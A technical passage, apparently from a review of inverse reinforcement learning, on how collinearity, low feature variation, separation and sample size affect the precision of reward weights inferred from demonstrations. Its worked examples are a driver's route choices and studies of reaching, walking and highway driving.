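The increase in variance has a simple formula for any number of features. Suppose the analyst raises weight k by one unit and adjusts the other weights to keep the predicted choices as close as possible to what they were. The best adjustment uses the coefficients a_j from the linear prediction of x_k, so the only change left in w·x is the remainder e. At a temperature of 1, the curvature of the loss along this path is the average of p(1 − p)e², and the variance of the estimate is

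1/(n × average of p(1 − p)e²).

If the analyst already knew the other weights, the whole of x_k would be informative, and x_k would replace e in this formula. The ratio of the two variances is the *variance inflation factor*,

VIF_k = 1/(1 − R_k²),

where R_k² is the share of the mean square of x_k that the other features predict. In the two-route example R² is r², so the factor is about 50 at r = 0.99. The standard error is √50, or about seven times, what it would be for unrelated features, and the driver would have to make about 50,000 choices to bring it back to 0.063.

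Unlike the condition number, the inflation factor does not depend on units, because switching from minutes to seconds multiplies x_k and e by the same amount. It measures only collinearity. A direction can also be weak because a feature hardly varies, and that feature can have a large standard error even if its inflation factor is 1.

When the dynamics are random, this factor holds for maximum likelihood but not for the min-max fit. Suppose traffic adds a random amount to each trip, with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes on every route. By the formula H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/n, this increases the variance of the min-max estimate of the weight on time by 16/n if the savings are unrelated, and by 16/n times the square of the inflation factor if they are correlated. At r = 0.99, traffic raises the standard error of the min-max estimate from 0.45 to about 6.4, while that of the maximum likelihood estimate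 stays at 0.45. The approximation is not accurate for errors as large as 6.4, but the result does show that the min-max fit could not separate time from distance in this case.

### Groups of features with modest correlations

An analyst who wants to cover everything the expert might value tends to use many features. Arora and Doshi point out that the features must also distinguish between different aspects of the expert's preferences. The usual check is a table of pairwise correlations, which can miss near-collinearity among three or more features.

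Suppose x₁ is the time saved on motorways, x₂ the time saved on local roads, and x₃ the total time saved according to a separate, slightly noisy record. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent with a standard deviation of 1, and let x₃ = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation of x₃ with each of the others is 1/√2.01, or about 0.71. A single pairwise correlation of that size would only about double the variance of a weight's estimate, but x₁ and x₂ together predict all of x₃ except the noise. The variance of x₃ is 2.01 and that of the noise is 0.01, so the inflation factor is 201 for x₃, and it is 101 for both x₁ and x₂.

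If the total had ten independent parts instead of two, no two features would have a correlation above 0.32, but the total's inflation factor would be about 1,000. To find such a relationship, an analyst has to regress each feature on all the others or compute the eigenvalues of H.

### Which correlation matters

Time and distance both increase on longer trips, so they are highly correlated in almost any log of journeys. This correlation can greatly overstate how hard it is to estimate their separate reward weights, because the driver does not choose how far away the destination is.

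Suppose the driver's trips vary in length with a standard deviation of 10 km and take about 1.5 minutes per kilometre. Each trip has two possible routes, whose differences in time and distance are unrelated and have the same spread as before. The correct inflation factor is 1, because each choice compares two routes to the same place, so the length of the trip cancels and only the differences between the routes matter. Using the correlation between time and distance across the recorded trips, which is about 0.998, would wrongly give a factor of about 200.

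Correlation across states can also make two features look separable when they are not. Suppose a motorway has a toll plaza a few kilometres before a bridge, with no exit between them. No single stretch of road has both, so the two features are negatively correlated across stretches. But every route that includes one includes the other, so the driver's choices cannot reveal separate weights for them. The feature advantages in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula for H account for this because they cover the rest of the trip.

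Choices also contribute unequally to H, because each is weighted by p(1 − p). Suppose that one road has a toll that lowers its reward by 5 units on half of the days. The correlation between the time and distance savings is −0.99 on toll days, +0.99 on the other days, and zero over all days. The driver avoids the toll more than 99% of the time, so p(1 − p) is tiny on toll days and they contribute little to H. Weighted by p(1 − p), the correlation is about 0.94 and the inflation factor is about 8.

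Liao and Valliant (2025), in *Collinearity diagnostics in generalized linear models fitted with survey data*, make the same point about logistic regression in general: the relevant matrix is the information matrix, which depends on the fitted probabilities as well as the predictors. Their inflation factor for data without survey weights is the one above.

"Correlation" has several meanings in this field, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice models, warns that they are not interchangeable. For example, two routes that share a road may also share hidden influences on the driver. This kind of correlation can arise even when the features themselves are unrelated, and it is a reason to change the choice model.

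### Diagnostics and thresholds

Liao and Valliant illustrate their diagnostics with a United States health survey. They fitted a logistic regression for obesity to 6,682 adults, using age, sex, ethnicity and nine measures of what each person had eaten and drunk the day before. Calories are close to a fixed sum of protein, carbohydrates, fat and alcohol, and the inflation factor was 3,391 for calories and 1,334 for total fat.

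In the full model, the coefficient on saturated fat was −0.075, which would mean that people who eat more of it are less likely to be obese. After Liao and Valliant removed most of the variables with the largest inflation factors, it was +0.022. They present the negative sign as an anomaly due to collinearity, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it, since the estimate was more than three standard errors below zero. Unlike the coefficient in the reduced model, the one in the full model estimates what happens if saturated fat rises while calories, total fat and every other nutrient stay the same. Few people's diets differ in that way, so the estimate depends heavily on the model having the right form. Age is a clearer example of inflated variance. Its coefficient was 0.012 in both models, but the standard error fell from 0.009 in the full model to 0.004 in the reduced one.

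The inflation factor also depends on whether the model has a constant term. In a route-choice model, the constant would represent a preference for route A itself. Without a constant, R² is calculated from mean squares around zero instead of around the average, so two features can be nearly collinear just because both usually favour the same route. If route A's average savings in time and distance are each three times their standard deviation, and the daily variations are unrelated, the ordinary correlation is zero but the inflation factor is about 5. Liao and Valliant derive a version of the factor for each case. In their full model, the factor for age was 113 without the adjustment for a constant and 8 with it.

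Statisticians often treat an inflation factor of 10 as a sign of serious collinearity. Another rule uses the *condition index*, the square root of the condition number after rescaling the features to equal length. Values of 5 to 10 indicate weak dependence, and values over 30 indicate moderate to strong dependence. Liao and Valliant describe the cutoffs for the inflation factor as somewhat arbitrary. The two rules can also disagree. In the two-route example at r = 0.99, the inflation factor is 50, five times its threshold, but the condition index is only 14. Huang, Jou and Cho (2016), in *A new multicollinearity diagnostic for generalized linear models*, found that a weighted inflation factor measures the severity of collinearity more reliably than the condition number.

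Neither rule accounts for the number of demonstrations. At r = 0.9 the inflation factor is 5.3, which passes the test, yet with 1,000 choices the estimated weight on distance has the wrong sign a quarter of the time. At r = 0.99 the factor fails the test, but with 100,000 choices the standard error would be 0.045 and the sign would almost always be right. This is consistent with simulations by Tay (2017), a transport researcher. Tay criticises the common practice of excluding highly correlated variables and shows that including them does not necessarily cause significant estimation problems. The standard error shows whether a weight is precise enough to use, and the inflation factor explains why a standard error is large.

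### Costs recovered from reaching and walking

Researchers who study human movement often work with overlapping features. In *inverse optimal control*, they assume that a person's movements minimise a weighted sum of costs, such as effort and jerkiness, and infer the weights from recorded motion. In the simulations below, as in the linear-quadratic studies, the expert is exactly optimal, so the curvature depends on how much the optimal movement changes when a weight changes. Two costs are near-collinear if changing one weight alters the movement in almost the same way as changing the other, up to a constant factor.

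In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) simulated a two-joint arm reaching for a point in front of the body in 1.2 seconds. The arm minimised a weighted sum of five costs: joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and change in torque. They added noise to the angle of each joint at 11 levels from 0.1 to 10 degrees, and for each combination of levels they estimated the weights from a single noisy movement. They searched for the weights whose optimal movement came closest to the recorded angles.

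Most noise levels caused little error in the weights, while the error in the movement grew steadily with the noise. At some levels, however, the weights were wrong even though the recovered movement matched the true one. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to correlated costs, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Changing their balance barely changes the optimal movement, so the fit can shift the weights a long way to match the noise slightly better. They call this overfitting and recommend using more than one movement.

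Their explanation agrees with the theory, but they did not test it. They could have measured how similarly the costs affect the movement, or repeated the fits with jerk left out. Each fit also started from a random guess, so the solver may sometimes have stopped before it reached the best weights. This is most likely where the loss is nearly flat, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart from the errors alone.

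Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2019) come closer to a test in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, because they changed the list of cost terms. They simulated a walker with two thighs, two shins and a torso, which minimised a weighted sum of hip torque, knee torque and the rate of change of torque. Their algorithm takes a single step as input and searches for weights that give that step a lower weighted sum than a growing set of alternatives. It then keeps the weights whose optimal step is closest to the observed one. With the correct list of cost terms and no other errors, the average error in the weights was below 1%.

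Rebula and colleagues then gave the algorithm three distractors, costs that had played no part in producing the step: the angle of the torso, the deviation from a set step length, and the height of the swinging foot. In separate tests, they added noise equal to 5% of the signal, made the legs in the model 10% too heavy, or made the model walk 10% too fast. Of the four tests, the one with distractors produced the largest error in the weights, but its recovered step was about ten times as accurate as in the other three. Noise produced the largest error in the step and the smallest error in the weights.

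Collinearity should produce that contrast. The noisy test used only the three true costs, which affect the step in clearly different ways, so there was no poorly constrained combination of weights for the noise to distort. The test with distractors had no measurement noise. The correct weights would have reproduced the step almost exactly, and the algorithm came close to them in earlier rounds. It then settled on weights that gave a slightly smaller error in the step but put substantial weight on the distractors. When the loss is this flat, small numerical errors are enough to move the fitted weights away from the correct ones.

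Rebula and colleagues tried four sets of true weights, however, and the distractors received substantial weight only with the baseline set, in which all the weights were equal. As with the driver and the toll, how easily the same features can be separated depends on whose demonstrations are used. The study did not test distractors and noise together, though an analyst would face both in recordings of real people.

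Rebula and colleagues also mention pairs of costs that would be hard to separate in any single recording. The square and the cube of a joint's torque are highly correlated, and jerk is nearly proportional to the rate of change of torque because force is proportional to acceleration. The reaching study's five costs included both jerk and torque change.

### Noise sensitivity from the fitting method

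Noise can cause wrong weights even without collinearity, because some fitting methods are very sensitive to it. At an optimal movement, no small change that respects the constraints can reduce the total cost, and the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the equations that express this. A popular shortcut inserts the recorded movement into these equations and picks the weights that violate them least. This is fast because it avoids solving for an optimal movement, but it treats the recording as exactly optimal.

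Even a little noise can make that assumption badly wrong. Suppose an analyst records a joint angle every 0.01 seconds with an error of 0.1 degrees and calculates acceleration from successive readings without smoothing. The error in the acceleration is √6 × 0.1/0.01², or about 2,400 degrees per second squared, while the true acceleration in a smooth 90-degree movement lasting 1.2 seconds peaks at about 360 degrees per second squared. Costs based on acceleration or torque would consist mostly of noise.

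Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022), in *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, used the singular values of the matrices in this kind of fit to judge when its results are reliable. According to Bečanović and colleagues, Colombel and colleagues found large errors in both the weights and the movement with noise of only 0.1 degrees. Bečanović and colleagues' own method worked for most noise levels up to 10 degrees on the same kind of two-joint arm, which suggests that much of the sensitivity comes from the shortcut rather than the costs. Bečanović and colleagues also cite proofs that the shortcut is statistically inconsistent with noisy data, so its estimates need not approach the true weights as recordings accumulate.

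The shortcut can also fail when the recording covers only part of a movement. In *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations*, Jin and colleagues found that the shortcut's estimates depended heavily on where the recording started. The shortcut doesn't account for what happens after the recording ends, and it has to estimate many auxiliary variables along with the weights, so the solution may not be unique. Their recovery-matrix method can use a segment that begins anywhere in the movement.

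Errors in the recorded features do more damage when the features are collinear. In the two-route example, suppose the recorded savings have independent errors of about 9 seconds and 100 metres, a tenth of a standard deviation. If the savings are uncorrelated, these errors shrink the estimated weights by about 1%. At r = 0.99, they double the apparent variance in the weak direction and halve the estimated difference between the weights, so the estimates centre on (0.25, 0.15) instead of (0.3, 0.1). More trips would not correct this bias. The calculated standard error also falls from 0.45 to 0.32, which makes the biased estimates look more precise. Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024) model such errors in *Inverse optimal control as an errors-in-variables problem* and prove that their estimates converge to the true weights for linear systems with quadratic features and additive zero-mean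 noise.

An analyst can check for both problems by generating many artificial data sets from the fitted weights, with realistic noise, and refitting each one with the same method. If the new estimates centre on the original weights but spread widely along one direction, that direction is weak, and the analyst can use the inflation factors to check whether collinearity is the reason. If the estimates centre somewhere else, and still do when each data set is much larger, the fitting method is the cause.

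## Features that barely vary across demonstrations

A feature's weight can be imprecise even if the feature is unrelated to all the others, because choices between options that hardly differ in that feature carry little information about its weight.

Take the driver's 1,000 choices again, with unrelated savings in time and distance, and suppose that both routes now charge tolls. The money saved by taking route A averages zero, has a standard deviation of 10 cents and is unrelated to the other savings. The driver's weight on money is 0.5 per dollar, as before. With p(1 − p) close to 1/4, the standard error of that weight is

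1/√(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.1²) = 0.63.

This standard error is larger than the weight itself, and the estimate has the wrong sign in about 21% of samples. A feature with a standard deviation of 1 would need a correlation of 0.995 with another feature to have a standard error this large, and dropping the other feature would then restore the precision. Here, dropping time and distance leaves the standard error at 0.63.

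Changing the units does not help either. In cents, the weight is 0.005 and its standard error is 0.0063, so the error is still 1.26 times the weight. If the analyst measures the toll in standard deviations, as with time and distance, the condition number falls from 100 to 1 and the standard error to 0.063, but the weight also falls, to 0.05. For choices near even odds, the relative error is 2/(|w|s√n), where s is the standard deviation of the feature difference. The product |w|s is how much the feature typically changes the reward difference, and it is the same in any units. An analyst would need about 700 choices for time and 25,600 for the toll to bring the relative error down to 25%. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) divides each feature by its largest value in the data to cancel differences in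 scale, which makes the weights easier to compare but adds no information about them.

### Where the variation goes missing

Sometimes the available actions all lead to nearly the same amount of a feature. If route A has a tunnel that shelters the car for one minute, the two routes differ slightly in exposure to rain on wet days. The weight on rain exposure is then barely identifiable.

Other features differ a lot between options, but only in a few choices. A feature that differs by one unit in 1% of choices has a mean squared difference of 0.01, the same as the toll. When the two options are equally likely to be chosen, its weight also has a standard error of 0.63 after 1,000 choices.

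An expert's own preferences can make a situation rare. Suppose the driver takes a mountain road on 1% of trips, and only there has to choose between a tunnel and the summit. In 1,000 trips, that choice adds to the curvature only about ten times. The other 990 trips provide some evidence that the mountain road as a whole is unattractive, but they can't separate the effect of the tunnel from that of the gradient or the extra time.

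### Consistent experts

Choices also carry little information when the expert is almost certain to pick one option, as the toll road example showed. At p = 0.99, p(1 − p) is about 0.01. A thousand such choices carry about as much information as 40 at even odds, so the standard errors are about five times as large as they would be with a thousand choices at even odds.

An expert who is consistent on most days can still face some choices between routes with nearly equal rewards. At a temperature of 1, larger weights make a driver more consistent. Let B be the length of the weight vector, and let the feature differences be independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The difference in reward between the routes then has a standard deviation of B. The driver's choice is uncertain only when that difference is within a few units of zero, and for large B the share of such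 choices is proportional to 1/B.

The curvature therefore falls as 1/B in directions perpendicular to w. It falls as 1/B³ along w, because the feature combination in that direction is only about 1/B in size in the close calls, and the curvature depends on its square. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) prove in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that the curvature matrix has this form up to constant factors.

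An error at right angles to w changes the ratios between weights, while an error along w changes only their overall size. With 1,000 choices, raising B from 1 to 10 reduces the standard error in each direction at right angles to w from 7% of the length of w to 1.6%. The standard error of the overall size rises from 8% to 9%, and reaches about 28% at B = 100. A consistent driver's choices therefore reveal the exchange rate between minutes and dollars very precisely, because the driver switches routes almost exactly where the two are equally good, but it is harder to establish how strongly the driver feels about either minutes or dollars.

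Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, find that consistency also changes how fast the ratios become precise. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of choices needed to estimate the direction of w to within an error of ε grows as 1/ε² if B is moderate, but only as 1/ε once B exceeds about 1/ε. In the second case, halving the error takes about twice as many choices instead of four times as many.

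These results depend on having many choices between options with nearly equal reward. The toll road example had none, so the demonstrator's consistency made the estimate of the scenery weight less precise. Chardon and colleagues also study features that take only two values, where the reliability of the estimate depends heavily on the direction of w.

### Separation and infinite estimates

Standard errors can mislead when only a handful of choices are informative. Suppose that on ten of the 1,000 days, roadworks leave a gravel stretch on one of two otherwise equal routes, and that the driver's weight on avoiding gravel is 2. The driver avoids it with probability 0.88 each time, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.98. With k avoidances out of ten, the maximum-likelihood estimate is log(k/(10 − k)), so it can take only 11 values:

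| Gravel avoided | Probability | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 28% | infinite |
| 9 of 10 | 38% | 2.2 |
| 8 of 10 | 23% | 1.4 |
| 7 of 10 | 8% | 0.8 |
| 6 or fewer | 2% | 0.4 or less |

If the driver avoids the gravel all ten times, a larger weight always fits better. The ten choices add 1.27 to the total loss at a weight of 2, 0.067 at 5 and 0.0005 at 10, but no finite weight brings their contribution to zero.

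Statisticians call this *separation*. For each recorded choice, let x be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. The data are separated if there is a direction v in which v·x is never negative and is positive at least once. Moving the weights along v then makes some recorded choices more likely and none less likely. Separation is complete if v·x is positive in every choice, and quasi-complete if it is zero in some, as on the 990 days without gravel. *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984) showed that the logistic regression estimate is infinite if and only if the data are separated. For whole trajectories, the min-max estimate is infinite when the demonstrations' average of some feature combination equals the highest average any policy could reach.

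When the best-fitting weight is infinite, software usually stops once the loss no longer improves noticeably and reports the weight it has reached. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) shows this with a survey of 659 people about trips to Lake Somerville in Texas. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual user fee had also visited. A standard logistic regression gave the fee a coefficient of 15.98, with a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98. An analyst could easily conclude that the fee is irrelevant and drop it, although paying it perfectly predicts a visit.

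The standard error is huge because it is calculated from the curvature at the reported estimate, where p(1 − p) is almost zero. If the fit for the gravel weight stopped at 15, the standard error would be about 570, and the usual test would not detect a preference. But a driver who did not mind gravel would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding it ten times out of ten.

Collecting more data usually solves the problem, but a strong preference requires more of it. With 100 gravel days instead of ten, the chance of separation is about 3 in a million for a weight of 2 and 16% for a weight of 4. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a related model even with about 5.5 million observations.

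Separation can also occur without a rare feature, because with many features, some combination of them may happen to fit every recorded choice. For d normally distributed features, Chardon and colleagues prove that a finite estimate is likely only if the number of choices is at least on the order of Bd. B is larger for more consistent experts, so consistency makes separation more likely here too.

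Theoretical work on IRL often hides the problem by limiting the weights in advance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow only weight vectors up to a fixed length, and Villin and colleagues assume that the analyst knows such a limit. The loss then always has a minimum, but with separated data the minimum lies on the limit. If the limit is 5, the gravel weight comes out at almost 5, and if it is 20, at almost 20. When an estimate lies on the limit, the analyst can raise the limit and refit to see whether the estimate grows too. The analyst can also use linear programming to check for a separating direction before fitting, and Rusch and colleagues provide software that identifies the features and observations responsible. Penalties on large weights keep the estimates finite but do not add the missing information.

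### Features the expert always avoids

The feature an expert cares about most may be the one that varies least in the demonstrations. Suppose that on each of 1,000 days, one of two otherwise equal routes passes an accident black spot:

| Weight on avoiding it | Expected trips past it | Standard error | Chance of no such trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 426 | 0.06 | 0% |
| 2 | 119 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 0.39 | 0.1% |
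| 8 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 4.7 | 96% |

With a weight of 8, most records contain no trip past the black spot, and the estimate from those records is infinite. The calculated standard error of 1.7 does not apply to them.

A record with no trips past the black spot still gives a lower limit on the weight. If the driver passes the spot with probability q each day, the chance of no such trip in n days is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 5% when q is about 3/n. A higher q would make the record unlikely, so the weight is probably at least log(n/3), or 5.8 for 1,000 days. Ten times as many days without such a trip would raise this limit by only 2.3, and there is no upper limit.

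The argument works only if the driver had some reason to go past the black spot. If that route is also worse by 3 units for other reasons, the lower limit on the weight drops to 2.8. If it is worse by 6 units, the driver would almost never have used it anyway, so the record is compatible with a weight of zero.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this comparison. They start with a known reward and a model of the environment without the suspected constraint. From these they calculate m, the probability that a demonstration would violate the constraint if the constraint did not exist. With deterministic dynamics, ruling out the violating trajectories multiplies the probability of every other trajectory by 1/(1 − m), so n demonstrations that all obey the constraint are (1 − m)⁻ⁿ times as likely if it exists.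 With 100 demonstrations, this factor is about 170 if m is 5% but only 2.7 if m is 1%. Among the constraints that no demonstration violates, the algorithm picks the one with the largest m. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) also ranks constraints by likelihood when the demonstrations cover only a small part of the state space.

The method depends on a correct starting reward, because it will treat a route the driver dislikes for an unmodelled reason as forbidden. A hard constraint also amounts to an infinite weight, so the result does not distinguish a driver who would never pass the black spot from one who would pass it to save an hour.

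*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrated ones, instead of estimating constraints or their costs. The method then steers the agent towards states that score well. This helps the agent return from unfamiliar states, but a harmless state that the experts had no reason to visit may score as badly as a dangerous one.

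### Zero variation and small variation

If the difference in tolls had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take 100,000 choices to estimate the toll weight with a standard error of 0.063. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the same precision would take ten million choices. If the tolls were always equal, no number of choices would be enough to estimate the weight.

A record alone may not show whether a feature varies rarely or never. If the routes differ in some feature once in 1,000 choices on average, 37% of records with 1,000 choices will contain no such difference. For those records, the maximum-likelihood loss doesn't depend on the feature's weight, so every value fits equally well. This differs from separation, where larger values always fit better. Software may print an ordinary-looking number in either case.

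To find out which case applies, the analyst has to check whether any action available in the environment would change the feature. If so, more demonstrations will eventually help, and changing the task may help sooner. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), for example, presents a method for choosing start and goal states that make demonstrations pass close to the region the expert avoids.

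### A safety feature that is never triggered

Huang, Wu and Lv fitted reward weights to recordings of drivers on a highway in the United States. Their model compares each five-second recording with a set of simulated alternatives, some of which end in a collision. If the recorded driver never collides but some alternatives do, the data are separated and the maximum-likelihood weight on collisions is minus infinity. If no alternative collides, the feature is constant and any weight on it fits equally well.

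The researchers fixed the collision weight at −10 and reported that this modelled the drivers better than learning it. At that weight, an alternative with the highest collision score in the data is about 22,000 times less likely than an otherwise equal one without a collision. The recordings could support a large negative weight, but they could provide little evidence for choosing between −10 and −20.

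Unsafe behaviour from a fitted model does not prove that the safety feature varied too little. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, fitted four weights separately to each of 5,581 lane changes on German motorways. The fit failed for 2,302 of them. When they put each of the other 3,279 models into the situation it had been fitted to, 26.7% collided with another car, although none of the human drivers had.

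Siebinga and colleagues examined individual cases and found that the collision feature had varied. The feature was a bell-shaped penalty of fixed size around each nearby car, and many drivers steered into the penalised area as they changed lanes. Only a low weight could explain that, and the model with the low weight then ran into the car ahead. The researchers accept that using one demonstration per model may be part of the problem, but argue that more data would not correct the shape of the feature. Their explanation is plausible, though it is based on a sample of trajectories. They could have tested it by fitting one set of weights to many lane changes. If the collision weight stayed low, that would suggest the problem was the feature and not a lack of data.

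### A constant feature

A feature that equals 1 at every step sums to the trajectory's length. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's setting, all trajectories have the same number of steps, so the feature's weight has no effect on behaviour. Scobee and Sastry's model includes trajectories of every length up to a maximum, so there the weight determines how much an extra step changes the total reward.

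In the driver example, each step lasts one minute, so the constant feature is travel time. An analyst who models every trip as a clip of the same length loses the evidence of how much the driver values time. Padding short trips with waiting at the destination has the same effect only if the feature keeps counting after arrival.

Even when trip lengths vary, a negative weight on the constant is not enough to show that the driver tends to choose shorter trips, because longer trips can follow more paths. If every step offers three equally good actions, there are three times as many 11-step trips as 10-step trips. At a temperature of 1, a weight of −log 3, or about −1.1, would then make all lengths equally likely.

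## How many demonstrations the weights require

The number of demonstrations needed depends on what has to be accurate. Different bounds limit the error in predicted behaviour, the error in the weights as measured by the curvature matrix H, or the plain distance between the estimated and true weights. For the same fit, these errors can differ by orders of magnitude.

The driver choosing between two toll-free routes has true weights of (0.3, 0.1) on time and distance saved, and the two savings have a correlation of 0.99. The estimates (0.9, −0.5) and (0.9, 0.7) are both at a Euclidean distance of 0.85 from the true weights. The curvature-weighted error, (ŵ − w)·H(ŵ − w), is 0.0018 for the first estimate and 0.36 for the second, because the loss is nearly flat in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other.

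A common measure of error in behaviour is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average amount by which a demonstration's log-probability under the expert's true policy exceeds its log-probability under the fitted one. For small errors, it is about half the curvature-weighted error, divided by the temperature. At (0.9, −0.5) it is 0.0009. Bounding the KL divergence is therefore almost equivalent to bounding the curvature-weighted error, and either can be small while a weight has the wrong sign.

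### Early guarantees on behaviour

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) and *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) give guarantees on the learned policy's behaviour. Their methods search for a policy whose expected features nearly match the expert's. If the expected features of two policies differ by a vector g, their average rewards differ by w·g, where w is the vector of reward weights. When g is short, this difference is small for every w of moderate length, so the analyst does not need to know w.

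The remaining error comes from the sample average φ̂ and shrinks as 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a modern version. Suppose that the true weight vector has length at most W and that feature returns have length at most F. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average reward that the fitted policy loses relative to the expert is at most

2W[√(2 tr(Σ) log(2/δ)/n) + 4F log(2/δ)/n],

plus a term proportional to the temperature. Here tr(Σ), the *trace* of the covariance matrix Σ, is the sum of the variances of the features. The matrix H does not appear, so flat directions in the loss do no harm. With 1,000 choices and a correlation of 0.99, the fitted policy's average reward typically differs from the driver's by 0.006, which is worth about two seconds of travel time. Yet about two-thirds of such fits give one of the weights the wrong sign.

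A similar argument gives a slow rate for the loss. Let w* be the weights that minimise L, the loss with unlimited data. Because ŵ minimises the loss on the sample,

L(ŵ) − L(w*) ≤ (ŵ − w*)·(φ̂ − φ_E).

If both weight vectors have length at most W, the right-hand side is at most 2W times the length of φ̂ − φ_E. This bound shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count Syed and Schapire's result among those with this rate. However, ŵ − w* should also shrink as demonstrations accumulate. If it shrinks as 1/√n, the right-hand side itself shrinks as 1/n, and a tenfold reduction takes only ten times as many demonstrations.

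### A 1/n bound on the curvature-weighted error

The main theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proves the 1/n rate for finite samples. It makes these assumptions:

- The demonstrations are n independent trajectories from one expert policy.
- The reward is linear in the features, and the weight vector has length at most W.
- The features collected from any step to the end of the trajectory sum to a vector of length at most F.
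- The smallest eigenvalue of H at w*, written λ, is positive.
- The temperature β is positive, and the analyst knows the dynamics well enough to compute J*, the best achievable total of reward and entropy.

The theorem holds even if the expert is not soft-optimal. In that case, w* is the best-fitting weight vector within the model, and the theorem bounds the distance to that vector, regardless of what the expert really values. The theorem also does not require the expert to visit every state, unlike an earlier result on recovering weights by the same researchers.

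The size of the bound depends on a quantity called the *effective dimension*. For large n, the error in the weights is approximately H⁻¹(φ̂ − φ_E), so the curvature-weighted error is approximately

(φ̂ − φ_E)·H⁻¹(φ̂ − φ_E).

The covariance of φ̂ is Σ/n, so the average of this expression is d*/n, where

d* = tr(ΣH⁻¹)

is the effective dimension. If the dynamics are deterministic, the start is fixed and the expert is soft-optimal, then Σ = βH and d* is βd, where d is the number of weights. The eigenvalues cancel because a direction with little curvature also has little sampling noise.

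The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(ŵ − w*)·H(ŵ − w*) ≤ C[d* log(1/δ)/n + F² log²(1/δ)/(λn²)],

provided that

n ≥ C′ · (B/(βλ)) · log(1/δ) · max(Bd*/β, F).

C and C′ are numerical constants, and B is an upper bound on the length of Z, the sum of the feature advantages along a trajectory. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, B can be 2F, but in general it may have to be 2F times the number of steps. Under the same conditions, the KL divergence between the expert and the fitted policy exceeds the smallest value possible in the model by at most an amount of the same order divided by β.

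For a correct model with d weights, fitted by maximum likelihood to n demonstrations, the average KL divergence in large samples is d/(2n). Ziebart and colleagues fitted 22 weights to about 1,850 taxi trips. If their model had been exactly right, the average divergence would have been about 0.006 per trip, however strongly the 22 features were correlated.

An analyst who only wants to imitate the expert could skip the reward and fit a policy directly, which is called *behavioural cloning*. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, behavioural cloning achieves the same d/n rate when the logarithm of the policy is linear in d features, up to normalisation. IRL has the advantage when a few reward weights produce a policy that would take many parameters to describe.

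### Why the theorem has a minimum sample size

The proof compares the slopes of L at ŵ and at w*. Sampling noise tilts the loss by φ̂ − φ_E, and ŵ is where the tilted loss reaches its minimum, so

(ŵ − w*)·(slope at ŵ − slope at w*) ≤ (ŵ − w*)·(φ̂ − φ_E).

If the curvature were constant, the left-hand side would equal the curvature-weighted error. Moving the weights by a distance D can change the curvature in any direction, but by at most a factor of exp(BD/β). Within a distance of β/B, that factor is at most e, so the left-hand side is at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the curvature-weighted error.

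By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the square root of the curvature-weighted error times the square root of (φ̂ − φ_E)·H⁻¹(φ̂ − φ_E). Dividing both sides by the square root of the curvature-weighted error leaves

√(curvature-weighted error) ≤ 1.6 × √[(φ̂ − φ_E)·H⁻¹(φ̂ − φ_E)].

A concentration inequality, which limits how far an average of independent vectors is likely to stray, then supplies the two terms of the bound.

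This argument works only if ŵ is within β/B of w*. Along a direction with curvature λ, the error could be as large as about √(d*/(nλ)). Keeping it below β/B requires n > B²d*/(β²λ), which is the main part of the minimum sample size, apart from log(1/δ) and a constant. The smallest eigenvalue therefore determines how many demonstrations are needed before the bound applies, even though it doesn't appear in the bound's leading term.

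Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version of the bound with no minimum sample size. Accounting for how curvature changes over the whole set of permitted weights can multiply the bound by as much as (1 + 2BW/β)². If the two-route savings never exceed three standard deviations, so that B is about 4.2, and W is 1, this multiplier is about 72, compared with 2.5 in the version with a minimum sample size.

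For behaviour alone, maximum likelihood needs no minimum. The relevant bound uses the squared *Hellinger distance*, another measure of the difference between two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 2. For a correct model, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it is at most of order

(d/n) log(e + WBn/(βd)) + log(1/δ)/n

for every n. This expression does not contain λ at all, so the fitted policy can be reliable long before the weights are.

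### A matching lower bound

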